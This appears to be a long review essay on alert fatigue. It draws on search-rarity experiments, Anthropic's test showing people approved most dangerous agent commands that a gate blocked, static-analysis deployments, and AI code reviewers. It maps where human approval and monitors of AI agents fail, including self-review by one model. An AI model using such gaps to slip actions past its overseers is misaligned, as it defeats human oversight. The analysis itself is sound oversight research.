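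These findings are tentative because each group had only eight students, and the difference in steering between the two groups with faulty aids was not statistically significant. The group with false alarms also heard nine times as many alerts as the group with misses. Dixon and colleagues say these extra interruptions may explain the result, so low precision may not be the only cause. Manzey and colleagues describe later studies with conflicting results on whether false alarms reduce trust in an aid's silence or only in its alerts.

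The conclusion also depends on what people can see for themselves. Students whose aid missed most failures still caught 95% of the missed ones, because the gauge was in front of them. When an agent monitor lets an action through, usually nobody else is looking at it, so a miss is more harmful than it was in this experiment.

### Missing what is rare

In another group of experiments, people search for a target without any alarm, and the experimenter varies how often the target is present. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed people images somewhat like the ones airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Fleck and Mitroff report those figures in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, along with a follow-up from 2007 in which 20 young adults looked for a tool among other objects. Half of the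 participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Share of images with a target | Missed, no corrections | Missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Participants in the second group missed 27% of the rarest targets before they corrected their answers. Many of them had evidently seen the tool just after pressing the key for "absent". Fleck and Mitroff therefore attributed most of the effect to hasty responses. If they are right, a pause of a few seconds between a person's approval and the agent's action would prevent some accidents, since a deletion is hard to undo. The pause would not help if the person never noticed the danger.

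Fleck and Mitroff doubted that rarity would make radiologists miss more, because doctors spend much longer on each image, and they cited a study in which rarity made no significant difference. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested this in a working clinic in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer. The news summary *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session. The effect therefore occurs in radiologists doing their normal work as well as in students doing rapid laboratory tasks.

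People also seem to track how often each kind of target appears. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), the paper behind that account, found that detection closely followed the logarithm of an item's frequency. A reviewer who often sees reckless deletions might therefore overlook a rare command that uploads a password file.

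It is less certain that people miss rare targets when they are paying attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the displays, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the task or about something else. People missed more targets when their minds wandered, and their minds wandered more when targets were rare. In most of the analyses, adding rarity to a model that already included mind wandering did little to improve its predictions. Dewis and colleagues don't claim that mind wandering explains everything, because the models without rarity were usually only slightly better. Their measure also relies on people's own reports, and letters are simpler than X-rays or shell commands. Still, mind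 wandering may well account for much of what earlier researchers attributed to the search itself.

Most remedies for the low-prevalence effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several that did not work, including a compulsory delay before answering, video recording of the searchers, and live feedback on which parts of the image they had not yet looked at. Adding known targets did help. In the paper's first experiment, 102 students searched 250 displays, 10% of which had a target. They found more of the real targets when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays with feedback, and false alarms stayed rare. Later experiments showed that the benefit comes mainly from making targets seem more common and barely extends to targets unlike the added ones.

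Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that an earlier version of the method, which used bursts of frequent targets, also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection beyond what two independent readers achieve.

### Three mechanisms behind "alert fatigue"

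The phrase "alert fatigue" covers at least three processes. The first is rational discounting, in which people learn that an alarm is usually false and decide that it is not worth answering, although the students who matched probabilities did this badly. The second is habituation, in which people stop noticing a prompt because they have seen it so often, however useful it is. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, cites research showing that repeated warnings receive less attention over time. In the third, people look at the item but miss the danger, because they stop looking too soon or are not thinking about that kind of danger.

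In practice the three can occur together, but their pure forms lead to different predictions. Each permission prompt counts as an alert here.

| | Precision rises, number of prompts unchanged | Fewer prompts, precision unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Rational discounting | People take more prompts seriously | No change |
| Habituation | No change | People notice more |
| Missing rare dangers | People miss fewer dangers of the kinds that have become common | Little change |

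If people miss dangers because they discount prompts, raising precision should help them catch more dangers of every kind, since they learn that a prompt is worth reading. If they miss dangers because dangers are rare, the gain should be limited to the kinds that now appear often, as it was with Becker and colleagues' planted targets.

If the number of prompts is fixed, precision can rise only if more of them concern real dangers, say 20 in 100 instead of two. But a company that improves its monitor usually removes false alarms, which raises precision and reduces the number of prompts at the same time. If its staff then pay more attention, any of the three mechanisms could be responsible. The distinction still matters in practice, because if habituation dominates, a team gains little from a more accurate monitor that interrupts people just as often.

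### A dangerous command among the prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports by far the largest controlled test of people who approve an agent's actions. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 paid testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run the dangerous command, because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic gave the same commands to its approval gate.

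The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The gate blocked 937, or 89%. The gate alone blocked 800 and the testers alone blocked six, which fixes the rest of the table:

| | Gate blocked | Gate allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added almost nothing as a second check. They caught six of the 116 commands that the gate allowed, which would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. They would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of the gate's, so the commands that got past the gate were apparently harder for people too. A person who saw only the few actions that a gate flagged as doubtful might do better than these testers, who had to review every action.

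Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the gate's rate stayed level.

With so many testers, chance could move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way, but it is less clear what the figure measures. Anthropic sells the gate, and it published the study to explain why the gate was becoming the default. The article gives the counts but does not list the commands. The testers had no files of their own to lose, and some may have approved a command because running it in a test environment seemed safe. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual.

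Their expertise is also unclear. The article calls them professional testers, but the caption of Anthropic's chart, reproduced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), calls them developers. Willison, a programmer who follows coding agents closely, readily accepts that an automatic gate is better than constant requests for approval, but he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about attacks that plant instructions in what the agent reads.

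More seriously, Anthropic gives no false-positive rate for the testers. Someone who refused one prompt in seven at random would also have blocked about 14% of the dangerous commands. Claude Code's ordinary users refuse about 3% of prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at that rate, a refusal raised the odds that a command was dangerous by a factor of about 4.5 on average, and by a factor of less than two late in a session. The comparison with the gate has the same weakness, since a gate that blocked everything would have scored 100%. However, the gate blocked 0.4% of safe actions in Anthropic's other tests, so indiscriminate blocking is unlikely to explain its score.

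### Which mechanism was at work?

scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses an informal experiment, a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. Across more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions, players missed about a third of the threats, but only 11.7% of the obviously destructive ones. By contrast, Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of commands that the company calls clearly dangerous.

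The players knew they were looking for threats, which made up about 34% of the commands. The gap therefore suggests that people can recognise many dangerous commands when they expect them, and that the testers were not expecting any. The comparison can't establish this, because the players chose to play and saw different commands from the testers.

The players also blocked a routine command that clears old build files 45% of the time, and only 20.8% of players caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Some of their success came from being more willing to refuse. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that when targets are rare, people usually report fewer of the real ones and raise fewer false alarms. Anthropic's testers may have become worse at telling dangerous actions from routine ones, or just more willing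 to approve actions in general, and we would need the missing false-positive rate to tell which.

Some wrong approvals happen because the prompt doesn't show what a command will do, so even a person who reads it carefully can approve it. The command that players missed most often, 64.7% of the time, was `npm run analyze`, which runs whatever the project's settings file has stored under that name, though the log above the prompt showed what that was. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports and counts uninformative prompts, which showed a command but not its effect on the user's files, as a contributing cause in 31 of them. This doesn't explain approvals of clearly dangerous commands well, unless many of the testers did not know what those commands meant.

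The fall from 17% to 5% fits habituation, but the other mechanisms predict it as well. A tester who has seen 50 harmless prompts has good reason to expect another. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for someone who starts with no opinion, puts the chance that the next one is dangerous at 1 in 52. The one dangerous command also made up a smaller share of the total as the number of harmless ones grew, and testers presumably got tired.

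The early and late figures also come from different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the position of that command. If it did not, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked through fastest.

The decline, whatever its cause, accounts for the smaller part of the failure. Testers were already approving about 83% of the dangerous commands early in their sessions, before much repetition. They may have brought the habit from other software. Rarity alone would not usually produce this many misses either, since people missed 30% to 40% of rare targets in most of the search experiments. But those people knew what they were looking for, and nobody had told Anthropic's testers to look for anything.

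A further experiment could separate the mechanisms by randomly assigning testers to see 10 or 50 prompts before the critical one, with either none or a fifth of those earlier prompts dangerous. If habituation is the main cause, the number of prompts should matter and the share of dangerous ones should not. If the share does matter, the vendor could test why by making the critical command a kind that the tester has not yet seen in the session. Testers who had seen dangerous prompts should catch it more often than those who had not if they had learned to take prompts seriously, but not if they had only learned to spot deletions. The vendor would also have to record how often people refuse the harmless prompts.

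## What happened when companies deployed static analysis and AI code review

The students in the laboratory alarm studies and Anthropic's testers had little to lose by ignoring an alarm, whereas developers have to deal with any bugs in the code they release. Google, Facebook and Coverity, which sells a static analyser, have each described how developers ignored warnings in some conditions and acted on them in others over several years of real work. Google and Coverity put much of the blame for ignored warnings on false alarms. Facebook's developers, however, ignored a tool that its makers considered fairly accurate, and began to use it when the warnings arrived at a better time.

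### Google's three attempts with FindBugs

FindBugs, an academic tool for Java programs, looks for patterns of code that tend to cause bugs, such as ignoring a return value that matters. In 2006 Google began running it every night over its entire codebase and putting the results on a dashboard. FindBugs found hundreds of bugs, but few engineers visited the dashboard. Sadowski and colleagues, who worked on Google's later tools, say this was because engineers had to leave their usual work to look at it and had trouble telling new warnings from old ones.

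A small team then began sorting each night's new warnings by hand and filing bug reports for the most important ones. In May 2009, Google also held a "Fixit" week, in which hundreds of engineers worked through FindBugs warnings.

| | Warnings | Share of those reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 9,473 | |
| Reviewed | 3,954 | 100% |
| Led to a bug report | 1,746 | 44% |
| Fixed | 640 | 16% |

Engineers fixed at most 37% of the issues they had reported, and that figure assumes every fix began with a report. Sadowski and colleagues conclude that many of the warnings were correct but not important enough to fix. This is plausible because the code was already in use, and tests and reviews had presumably caught its worst bugs.

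The results also show why Google wanted its own definition of a false positive. Here a warning counts as useless if it led to no positive action, even if it was correct. The share of useless warnings was 56% if a bug report counts as a positive action, but 84% if only a fix does.

In the third attempt, FindBugs ran on each proposed change and posted its warnings as comments in code review, where a second engineer reads a change before it enters the codebase. Developers could suppress false warnings and hide low-confidence ones. Google stopped posting these comments in 2011, when it replaced its review tool. Sadowski and colleagues explain that developers had lost confidence because of effective false positives, and that personal settings meant colleagues saw different warnings. Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues (2015) add in *Tricorder* that results often arrived late or out of date, so false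 alarms were one problem among several. In 2014, only 35 developers at Google ran FindBugs from the command line, 20 of them just once.

### Errors that stop the build and comments that do not

Google now shows most warnings in one of two places. The first is the compiler. A team that wants to add a compiler check first runs it over the whole codebase, generates a fix for every problem it finds, and sends the fixes to the code's owners for approval. Once no problems remain, the team turns the check on as an error, so new code with the same problem won't compile.

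One early check caught calls such as `checkNotNull("uid was null", uid)`. The arguments are in the wrong order, so the call tests the error message, which is never null, instead of the user ID. By January 2018, 162 people had contributed 733 checks to the Java tool alone.

Google requires its compiler checks to have no effective false positives, because a false alarm would stop a developer from building correct code. The checks must also be easy to understand and concern correctness, not style. Sadowski and colleagues acknowledge that these rules exclude many serious problems that a tool cannot always detect correctly or fix mechanically. Google gets its near-perfect precision partly by looking only for errors that are easy to recognise.

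Google runs other checks during code review, through a platform called Tricorder. It allows these checks an effective false-positive rate of up to 10%, because authors at that stage expect imperfect feedback and can decline it. By default, most checks comment only on changed lines. The reviewer also sees the comments and can tell when the author ignores one.

Google surveyed developers who had run into one of its compiler errors, and others who had received a fix for the same kind of error in existing code. The first group considered 74% of the issues real problems, and the second only 21%. Sadowski and colleagues attribute the gap to a "survivor effect", in which testing and review remove the harmful mistakes, so the ones still present in old code are mostly harmless. If they are right, the same check has a higher precision on new code because a larger share of the mistakes there matter,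 and both groups may have judged their warnings correctly rather than taking early warnings more seriously.

### Where the 10% limit comes from

Sadowski and colleagues say in a footnote that the first author initially chose the 10% limit "somewhat arbitrarily". They defend it as a sweet spot for developer satisfaction and say it matches the cutoff at other companies. *Tricorder* gives Coverity as an example, although Coverity's staff wrote in 2010 that they aimed for less than 20%. Neither Google paper compares how developers behave at 5%, 10% and 20%. The limit is a management rule that seems to have worked, but there is no evidence that developers' attention drops sharply once false alarms exceed it.

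To enforce the limit, Google counts clicks. A reviewer can click "Please fix" to ask the author to deal with a warning, and the author can click "Apply fix" to accept a correction that the tool proposes. Both can click "Not useful". Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues define an analyser's score as follows:

```
not-useful rate = Not useful / (Not useful + Please fix + Apply fix)
```

An analyser goes on probation if its rate reaches 10%, and the Tricorder team may switch it off at once if the rate exceeds 25%. The team usually works with the analyser's author instead, and by 2018 it had rarely had to remove an analyser permanently. In late 2014 the overall rate was typically about 5%, or under 4% excluding analysers on probation. The most successful analysers had rates of 0% to 3%. The daily totals for January 2018 were about 250 "Not useful" clicks, 5,000 "Please fix" clicks and 3,000 applied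 fixes, which give a rate of 3% under the formula.

Google uses these rates to enforce a limit on the share of effective false positives, but they don't measure that share. A warning that developers ignore is also an effective false positive, but it produces no click. Over one 90-day period, Tricorder produced an average of 93,000 findings a day, of which 716 received a "Please fix" click and 48 a "Not useful" click. Most of the others never appeared in a review because they concerned unchanged lines, but Google could not measure how many findings developers saw and ignored. The rates also miss some successes, since many developers fix a problem before the reviewer can ask for a fix. The true share could be well above or below 5%.

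The clicks are more convincing as a way to notice problems. In 2014 a bug in an analyser that checks documentation comments caused a sharp rise in "Not useful" clicks. The analyser's developer used the complaints to find the cause and released a fix about nine weeks later. Another check warned that a formatting function had received too many arguments. About once a week, someone complained that the warning was false. It was correct every time, because the function accepted only the placeholder `%s` and the people complaining had used others. The team explained this in the message, and the complaints stopped. If the team had counted only incorrect warnings, it would have had no reason to change the message.

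Google also learned that letting people mute warnings can hide a tool's faults. Developers had been using personal settings in its review tool to hide results without telling anyone. When Google removed those settings, users immediately complained about annoying results. Google then discovered that its C++ style checker had been running on files in another language, and that its HTML checker was so rarely helpful that it was better to switch it off.

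Some evidence suggests that the checks also affected the code itself. One Tricorder check flags a redundant call that makes C++ code harder to read. After the check began to appear in code review, the number of such calls across the codebase fell steeply. The problems flagged by other checks in the same family showed a similar fall or at least stopped growing in number. The timing suggests that developers read the warnings and changed their habits. But a redundant call is harmless and easy to recognise, so the result is weak evidence about serious flaws.

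### The same analyser at a different moment

Facebook's analyser Infer looks for errors that can crash a program, and can follow a problem through a long chain of functions. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) describes its first deployment, in which Infer ran once a night over the company's entire Android codebase. The team looked through the results and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best able to resolve them. The team had worked hard to reduce false alarms and thought fewer than 20% of the reports were false, yet developers acted on almost none of the reports.

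The team then had Infer comment on changes during code review, and developers fixed over 70% of the issues it reported. Developers explained that during review they are already thinking about the change, whereas a report about old code makes them drop their current problem and recall another. A review comment also nearly always goes to the person who made the change, while a nightly report may reach someone who has never worked on that code.

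The difference is far too large to be chance, even with so few issues in the first deployment. But the two groups of developers differed in which bugs they saw, as well as when they saw them. In code review, Infer normally reports only problems introduced by the code change under review, while the nightly run covered the whole codebase, including bugs that may have caused no trouble for years.

Distefano and colleagues write that the false-positive rate, by which they mean the share of reports that are false, was the same both times. That is doubtful, because the base rate of real bugs may well be higher in new code. They also say the rate is hard to measure in a large, fast-changing codebase, and they prefer to track how often people act on a report.

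Still, Infer's first deployment is good evidence that a low share of false alarms is not enough. It also makes the failure of Google's dashboard harder to interpret, since engineers might have neglected a perfectly accurate dashboard too.

Developers put up with more false alarms when they want help with a problem. In 2016 Facebook's Android engineers were about to let parts of the app run at the same time, and they asked the Infer team for a checker to find data races. These are errors in which one part of a program reads data while another is changing it. Developers fixed only about half of the issues the checker reported in the year to March 2018, but they said they appreciated the reports because data races are so hard to track down. If every unfixed report counts as an effective false positive, the checker's rate was about five times Google's limit.

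Facebook accepts more false alarms in Zoncolan, its analyser for security and privacy flaws, because a missed flaw can do so much harm. It sends each alert to someone who can deal with it. The most reliable kinds of alert go directly to the developer as comments on the code change. Less reliable ones go to a security engineer on call, who decides whether to involve the developer. The rest go on a list that security engineers search and sort when they review a project.

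In one six-month period, this system prevented 211 severe flaws from entering the codebase and found another 122 in existing code. People acted on close to 80% of the bugs Zoncolan reported. A list worked here because reviewing it was part of its readers' job, whereas Infer's nightly list had failed with ordinary developers.

### When customers stopped trusting a tool

Coverity had to persuade people outside the company to use its analyser. According to its staff, problems easily arose when more than 30% of its reports were false. People ignored the tool, and real bugs got lost among the false ones. Customers who no longer trusted the tool also dismissed complicated but correct reports as false, which lowered their trust further. Coverity aimed for less than 20% false reports from its established checks, and typically chose to raise fewer false alarms over finding more bugs.

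The first few reports mattered most. If roughly the first three were false, people tended to dismiss the whole tool. If errors were independent, the first three reports would all be false for fewer than 1 in 100 new users when 20% of reports are false, for about 1 in 37 at 30%, and for 1 in 8 at 50%. The real chances are probably higher, because an analyser's mistakes tend to cluster.

Customers also rejected some correct reports. One programmer insisted, wrongly, that C allows a program to write one element past the end of an array. Coverity responded by dropping some analyses whose results were hard to explain, and for many years it gave up on checking for concurrency errors such as data races. It therefore left real bugs unreported to protect its reputation, including some of the kind that Facebook's engineers had asked for help finding.

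Coverity's customers seem to have tolerated a lower share of false alarms than the participants in experiments by Manzey and colleagues, where widespread neglect began when half or more of the alarms were false. A developer may need many minutes to check a warning, and nothing bad happens straight away if they skip it. A customer trying out a product may also be looking for reasons not to buy it. But the 30% figure is a rule of thumb from people who had to sell the tool, and they published no data to check it against.

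### AI reviewers

Language models now review code too. They can comment on almost anything, while an analyser has a fixed set of checks. OpenAI's reviewer, which is part of the coding agent Codex, gives up some recall for precision. By October 2025 it handled more than 100,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) a day from outside the company. It also reviews every pull request inside OpenAI, where authors change their code after 52.7% of its comments, according to Trębacz and colleagues.

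OpenAI's tests suggest that a reviewer can sometimes raise fewer false alarms without missing more bugs. People rated the models' comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. GPT-5, a general model, found many serious problems when it could see only the change, but it also raised many false alarms. When it could also read the whole codebase and run code, it found more serious problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for code review improved it further.

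If a comment that leads to no change counts as an effective false positive, OpenAI's reviewer has a rate of 47.3%, nearly five times Google's limit. Yet engineers at OpenAI apparently use it, and more than 80% of the reactions to its comments are positive. Engineers may tolerate more such comments from an AI reviewer because the comments can be worth reading even when they lead to no change. But much of the difference may come from how the rates are measured. OpenAI's figure includes comments that engineers silently ignored, while Google measures its rate from clicks, which leaves out ignored warnings.

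The reviewer also checks code that Codex wrote. It comments on 36% of those pull requests, and 46% of the comments lead to a change, compared with 53% for code written by humans. Trębacz and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that oversight has not become meaningfully weaker. This is only modest reassurance, because the same underlying model writes and reviews the code. If it misses a mistake in both roles, it makes no comment, and the share of comments that lead to a change stays the same. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clean way to measure this directly.

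*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside these companies, examines what happened to 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers in 341 open-source Python projects. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) cites an estimate for AutoCommenter, a Google system that checks code against the company's written guidelines.

| Reviewer | What counts as success | Share of comments |
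|---|---|---|
| Codex inside OpenAI | The author changes the code | 52.7% |
| AutoCommenter at Google | The comment is resolved (estimate) | about 40% |
| Copilot, open-source projects | Someone marks the discussion resolved | 72.9% |
| Cursor, open-source projects | Someone marks the discussion resolved | 67.2% |
| Codex, open-source projects | Someone marks the discussion resolved | 54.8% |

These figures are not a ranking of the tools, because marking a discussion resolved takes one click and doesn't require changing the code. The tools also comment on different things. About 88% of the resolved comments from Cursor and Codex concerned functional defects, compared with 18% of those from Copilot. Many of Copilot's resolved comments suggested better documentation or another way to write the code.

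An unresolved comment may still be a good one. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments. In 114 of them, the developer had accepted the advice but left the discussion open. In 112, the developer had written the code that way deliberately, and in 67 the suggestion was wrong. But people had replied to only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments, or about 7%. The other 93% may have been wrong, trivial or unread. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin and Liang, 2026) examines how developers responded to another reviewer, CodeRabbit, and attributes rejections mainly to suggestions that were false, redundant, out of scope or in conflict with what the developer intended.

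Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) are much more critical in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*. They examined 3,109 pull requests, mostly to see how automated reviewers affect the outcome. When only automated reviewers had commented, projects merged 45% of pull requests into their code and developers abandoned 35%. When only humans had commented, the figures were 68% and 22%.

They then took the 98 abandoned pull requests with only automated comments and measured what share of the comments were "signal". A comment counted as signal if it contained keywords for serious problems, such as crashes and security flaws, or for important ones, such as poor performance. The researchers checked the matches by hand. In 59 of the 98 pull requests, at most 30% of the comments were signal. Twelve of the 13 automated reviewers averaged below 60% signal.

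Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that noise contributes substantially to abandonment, but their data cannot show this. They did not measure the noise in pull requests that succeeded, so it may have been just as high there. The pull requests that no person commented on may also have been ones that nobody on the project wanted. The study is also only partly about AI, because the reviewer with the most pull requests, 36 of the 98, was GitHub's security bot, which posts findings from static analysers such as CodeQL.

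The amount of noise a study finds also depends on how it defines noise. Copilot averaged only 20% signal in this study, although developers resolved 73% of its comments in the sample of Cynthia and colleagues. The studies used different samples and different standards. A suggestion to improve the documentation may contain none of the keywords and count as noise, even if the developer accepts it.

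### What a fix rate leaves out

None of these accounts isolates the effect of false alarms. Between FindBugs and Tricorder, Google reduced false alarms, attached suggested fixes, added a way to complain and removed personal settings. Facebook simultaneously changed when developers saw the reports and which bugs they saw. A company could separate these causes by giving a stricter version of the same tool to randomly chosen teams, at the same point in their work as the other teams, and comparing how often each group responds to the warnings that both versions raise. Neither Google nor Facebook describes such an experiment.

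The engineers who built the tools also wrote the company accounts, and they had an interest in showing success. Their reports of failure are more credible for that reason, because engineers at Google and Facebook had little to gain by reporting that colleagues ignored months of their work.

A fix rate can mislead even as a measure of success, because a change made after a comment does not always solve the problem. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives the example of a function that should accept only positive quantities but accepts −3. The programmer reformats the line, so the review platform treats the comment as outdated, though the function still accepts −3. A later change rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero. The next change solves the problem, and another reintroduces it.

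Alenezi tested a simple rule on 441 such problems in artificial code histories he had built. The rule, which treated a comment as resolved once the line under it changed, counted about 73% of the problems that were still there as resolved. Because the histories were artificial, this figure doesn't measure how often this happens in real projects, but any fix rate that counts changed lines or closed discussions has the same weakness.

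A fix rate is also silent about the bugs that nobody flagged. Suppose two reviewers check the same changes, which contain 20 bugs, and each fix removes one bug:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 10 | 30 |
| Comments that lead to a fix | 7 | 15 |
| Fix rate | 70% | 50% |
| Bugs that remain | 13 | 5 |

Reviewer A has the better fix rate but leaves more than twice as many bugs in the code. Reviewer B makes twelve more useless comments, but that matters little if the extra bugs it catches are serious. We therefore can't judge from OpenAI's 52.7% figure whether the company was right to prefer precision. Trębacz and colleagues also report fewer cases in which merged code later needed a bug fix, which would be better evidence, but they give no numbers.

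Facebook did more than the other companies to look for flaws its tool had missed. It compared Zoncolan's results with flaws found in other ways, such as manual security reviews and reports from outsiders, who are rewarded for finding them. Zoncolan had detected 43.3% of the severe security bugs. Facebook knew of about eleven flaws that Zoncolan should have found but missed. That is a minimum, because it includes only flaws that others discovered in the categories Zoncolan covers.

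A controlled experiment can count missed bugs accurately if the researchers know which bugs are in the code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarises one with expert developers, some of whom received a review written by a language model. The reviews drew these developers' attention to different parts of the code. The developers found more minor problems, but they did not find more of the serious ones or save any time.

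## What developers and security analysts say about ignored warnings

Researchers who work on static analysis usually blame false alarms when developers ignore a tool. *Memoir* (2026), which proposes a way to filter out false alarms, calls them the primary obstacle to the adoption of SAST tools. *On Improving the Adoption, Usability, and Retention of Static Application Security Testing* (2026), a literature review, found complaints about false positives in over two-thirds of the papers it covered. The next most common complaint, poor output, appeared in little more than half as many. But these counts measure what researchers write about, and when researchers asked developers directly, other complaints ranked higher than false alarms.

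### What developers complain about

*Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (Johnson, Song and colleagues, 2013) reports on interviews with 16 professional developers at a large company and four graduate students who had worked in industry. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and most participants ran a tool and explained aloud what they were doing. The researchers then counted how many people complained about each subject.

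| Subject | Developers who complained, of 20 |
|---|---|
| Understanding the results | 19 |
| Customising the tool | 17 |
| Fitting the tool into their work | 15 |
| The tool's output, including false positives | 14 |
| Support for teamwork | 9 |

The paper's abstract lists false positives first among the barriers, but the category that contains them came fourth. That category also includes long and badly organised lists of warnings, so fewer than 14 people may have complained about false alarms themselves. Some participants said false alarms would bother them less if the tool presented its results better. The table counts the people who raised each subject, which may not reflect how much it mattered to them. All the participants had used such tools, and the researchers had told them the goals of the study, which may have influenced their answers.

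A larger survey at Microsoft produced a similar ranking. For *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis*, Christakis and Bird (2016) contacted 2,000 randomly chosen developers, and 375 replied. The developers ranked unwanted checks that are on by default as their main difficulty with analysers, followed by bad warning messages and then false positives. Missed bugs ranked near the bottom.

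The first and third complaints overlap. A correct warning about a naming convention is useless to a developer who does not care about the convention, and Google would call it an effective false positive. Under this broader definition, false positives might well have been the top complaint.

Only 9% of the respondents, about 34 people, had used an analyser and then stopped. The most common reason, given by 24% of them, was that their team no longer required it. Another 21% could not find a suitable tool, and 18% had moved to a team or company that did not use one. False positives were not among the main reasons, but these figures leave out any developers who kept using an analyser and ignored its warnings.

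Christakis and Bird also asked developers how high an analyser's false discovery rate, the share of its results that are false, could be before they would reject the tool. A rate of 5% was acceptable to 90% of developers, 15% to 47%, and 20% to 24%. The paper advises designers to keep the rate below 15–20%, although more than half of the respondents would reject a tool at 15%.

These answers are a weak guide to behaviour, since people had to name a number without seeing any warnings. Respondents split almost evenly when asked to choose between fewer false alarms and fewer missed bugs. They ranked reliability ninth among 13 kinds of problem they wanted analysers to find, even though reliability errors caused 65% of the 256 serious Microsoft service incidents that Christakis and Bird examined.

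### Which warnings developers fix

*How Do Developers Act on Static Analysis Alerts?* (Imtiaz, Murphy and Williams, 2019) uses records of code changes to trace what developers did about 39,495 alerts in five open-source projects that had used Coverity for at least five years. Developers on all five projects confirmed that they monitored the alerts. They could mark an alert as false, or as "intentional" if it was correct but they had written the code that way on purpose.

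| Project | Fixed | Marked false | Marked intentional | Median days to a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 36.7% | 4.3% | 4.6% | 245 |
| Firefox | 48.4% | 7.4% | 7.6% | 124 |
| Samba | 27.4% | 2.5% | 1.7% | 39.5 |
| Kodi | 49.5% | 3.6% | 13.7% | 36 |
| Ovirt-engine | 31.3% | 44.0% | 7.0% | 96 |

Counting every unfixed alert as an effective false positive gives a rate between 51% and 73%. Few of Microsoft's developers said they would accept even 20%, yet these projects kept using Coverity. Their developers may be unusually tolerant, because Imtiaz and colleagues chose projects that had used Coverity for years. Microsoft's developers may also have meant something narrower by "false" than "not worth fixing".

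False alarms clearly mattered in Ovirt-engine, where developers marked 44% of all alerts as false. They said they never used any of Coverity's four features for reducing useless alerts. In the other four projects, false alarms explain a much smaller share of the unfixed alerts, at least in the recorded data.

The true share of false alarms in those four projects is probably higher than the table suggests, because developers never classified most alerts. Among the alerts they classified as a bug, false or intentional, between 11% and 38% were marked false. This range is biased upward because developers have more reason to classify false alerts, which keep coming back until someone dismisses them, than real ones, which disappear once someone fixes the code. Neither figure supports the claim that false alarms were the main cause in these four projects, though the claim could still be true if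 enough of the unclassified alerts were false.

The fix rates are also approximate. Imtiaz and colleagues counted an alert as fixed if someone had changed the affected file around the time the alert disappeared, but some of those changes may have had another purpose. In a check of 125 alerts linked to a specific change, the change's description confirmed the fix for 91.

Earlier studies found far lower rates. In one that Imtiaz and colleagues cite, Liu and others ran FindBugs on 730 Java projects and found that developers had fixed fewer than 1% of the problems. But the researchers ran the tool themselves on old versions of the code, so the developers may never have seen the warnings, and we can learn little from this result about why people ignore warnings they receive.

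### Alarms that are true but harmless

Developers on Linux and Firefox marked about as many alerts intentional as false, and those on Kodi marked almost four times as many intentional as false. Security analysts make a similar distinction. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who monitor company networks in security operations centres and interviewed 21 from seven centres. Fourteen of the 20 surveyed agreed that their tools often raise false alarms, and two disagreed.

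The paper's title comes from a lead analyst who said that 99% of his centre's alarms were false but the team still had to look at them. An analyst at another centre distinguished false alarms from "benign triggers", in which the tool correctly detects what it was designed to detect but the activity has a legitimate purpose. For example, an alarm may report an outdated version of Java that a company has decided to keep.

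Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that benign triggers made up most of the 99%. This is plausible, but they relied on analysts' impressions and did not count the alarms. The analysts who described benign triggers also worked at different centres from the analyst who gave the 99% figure.

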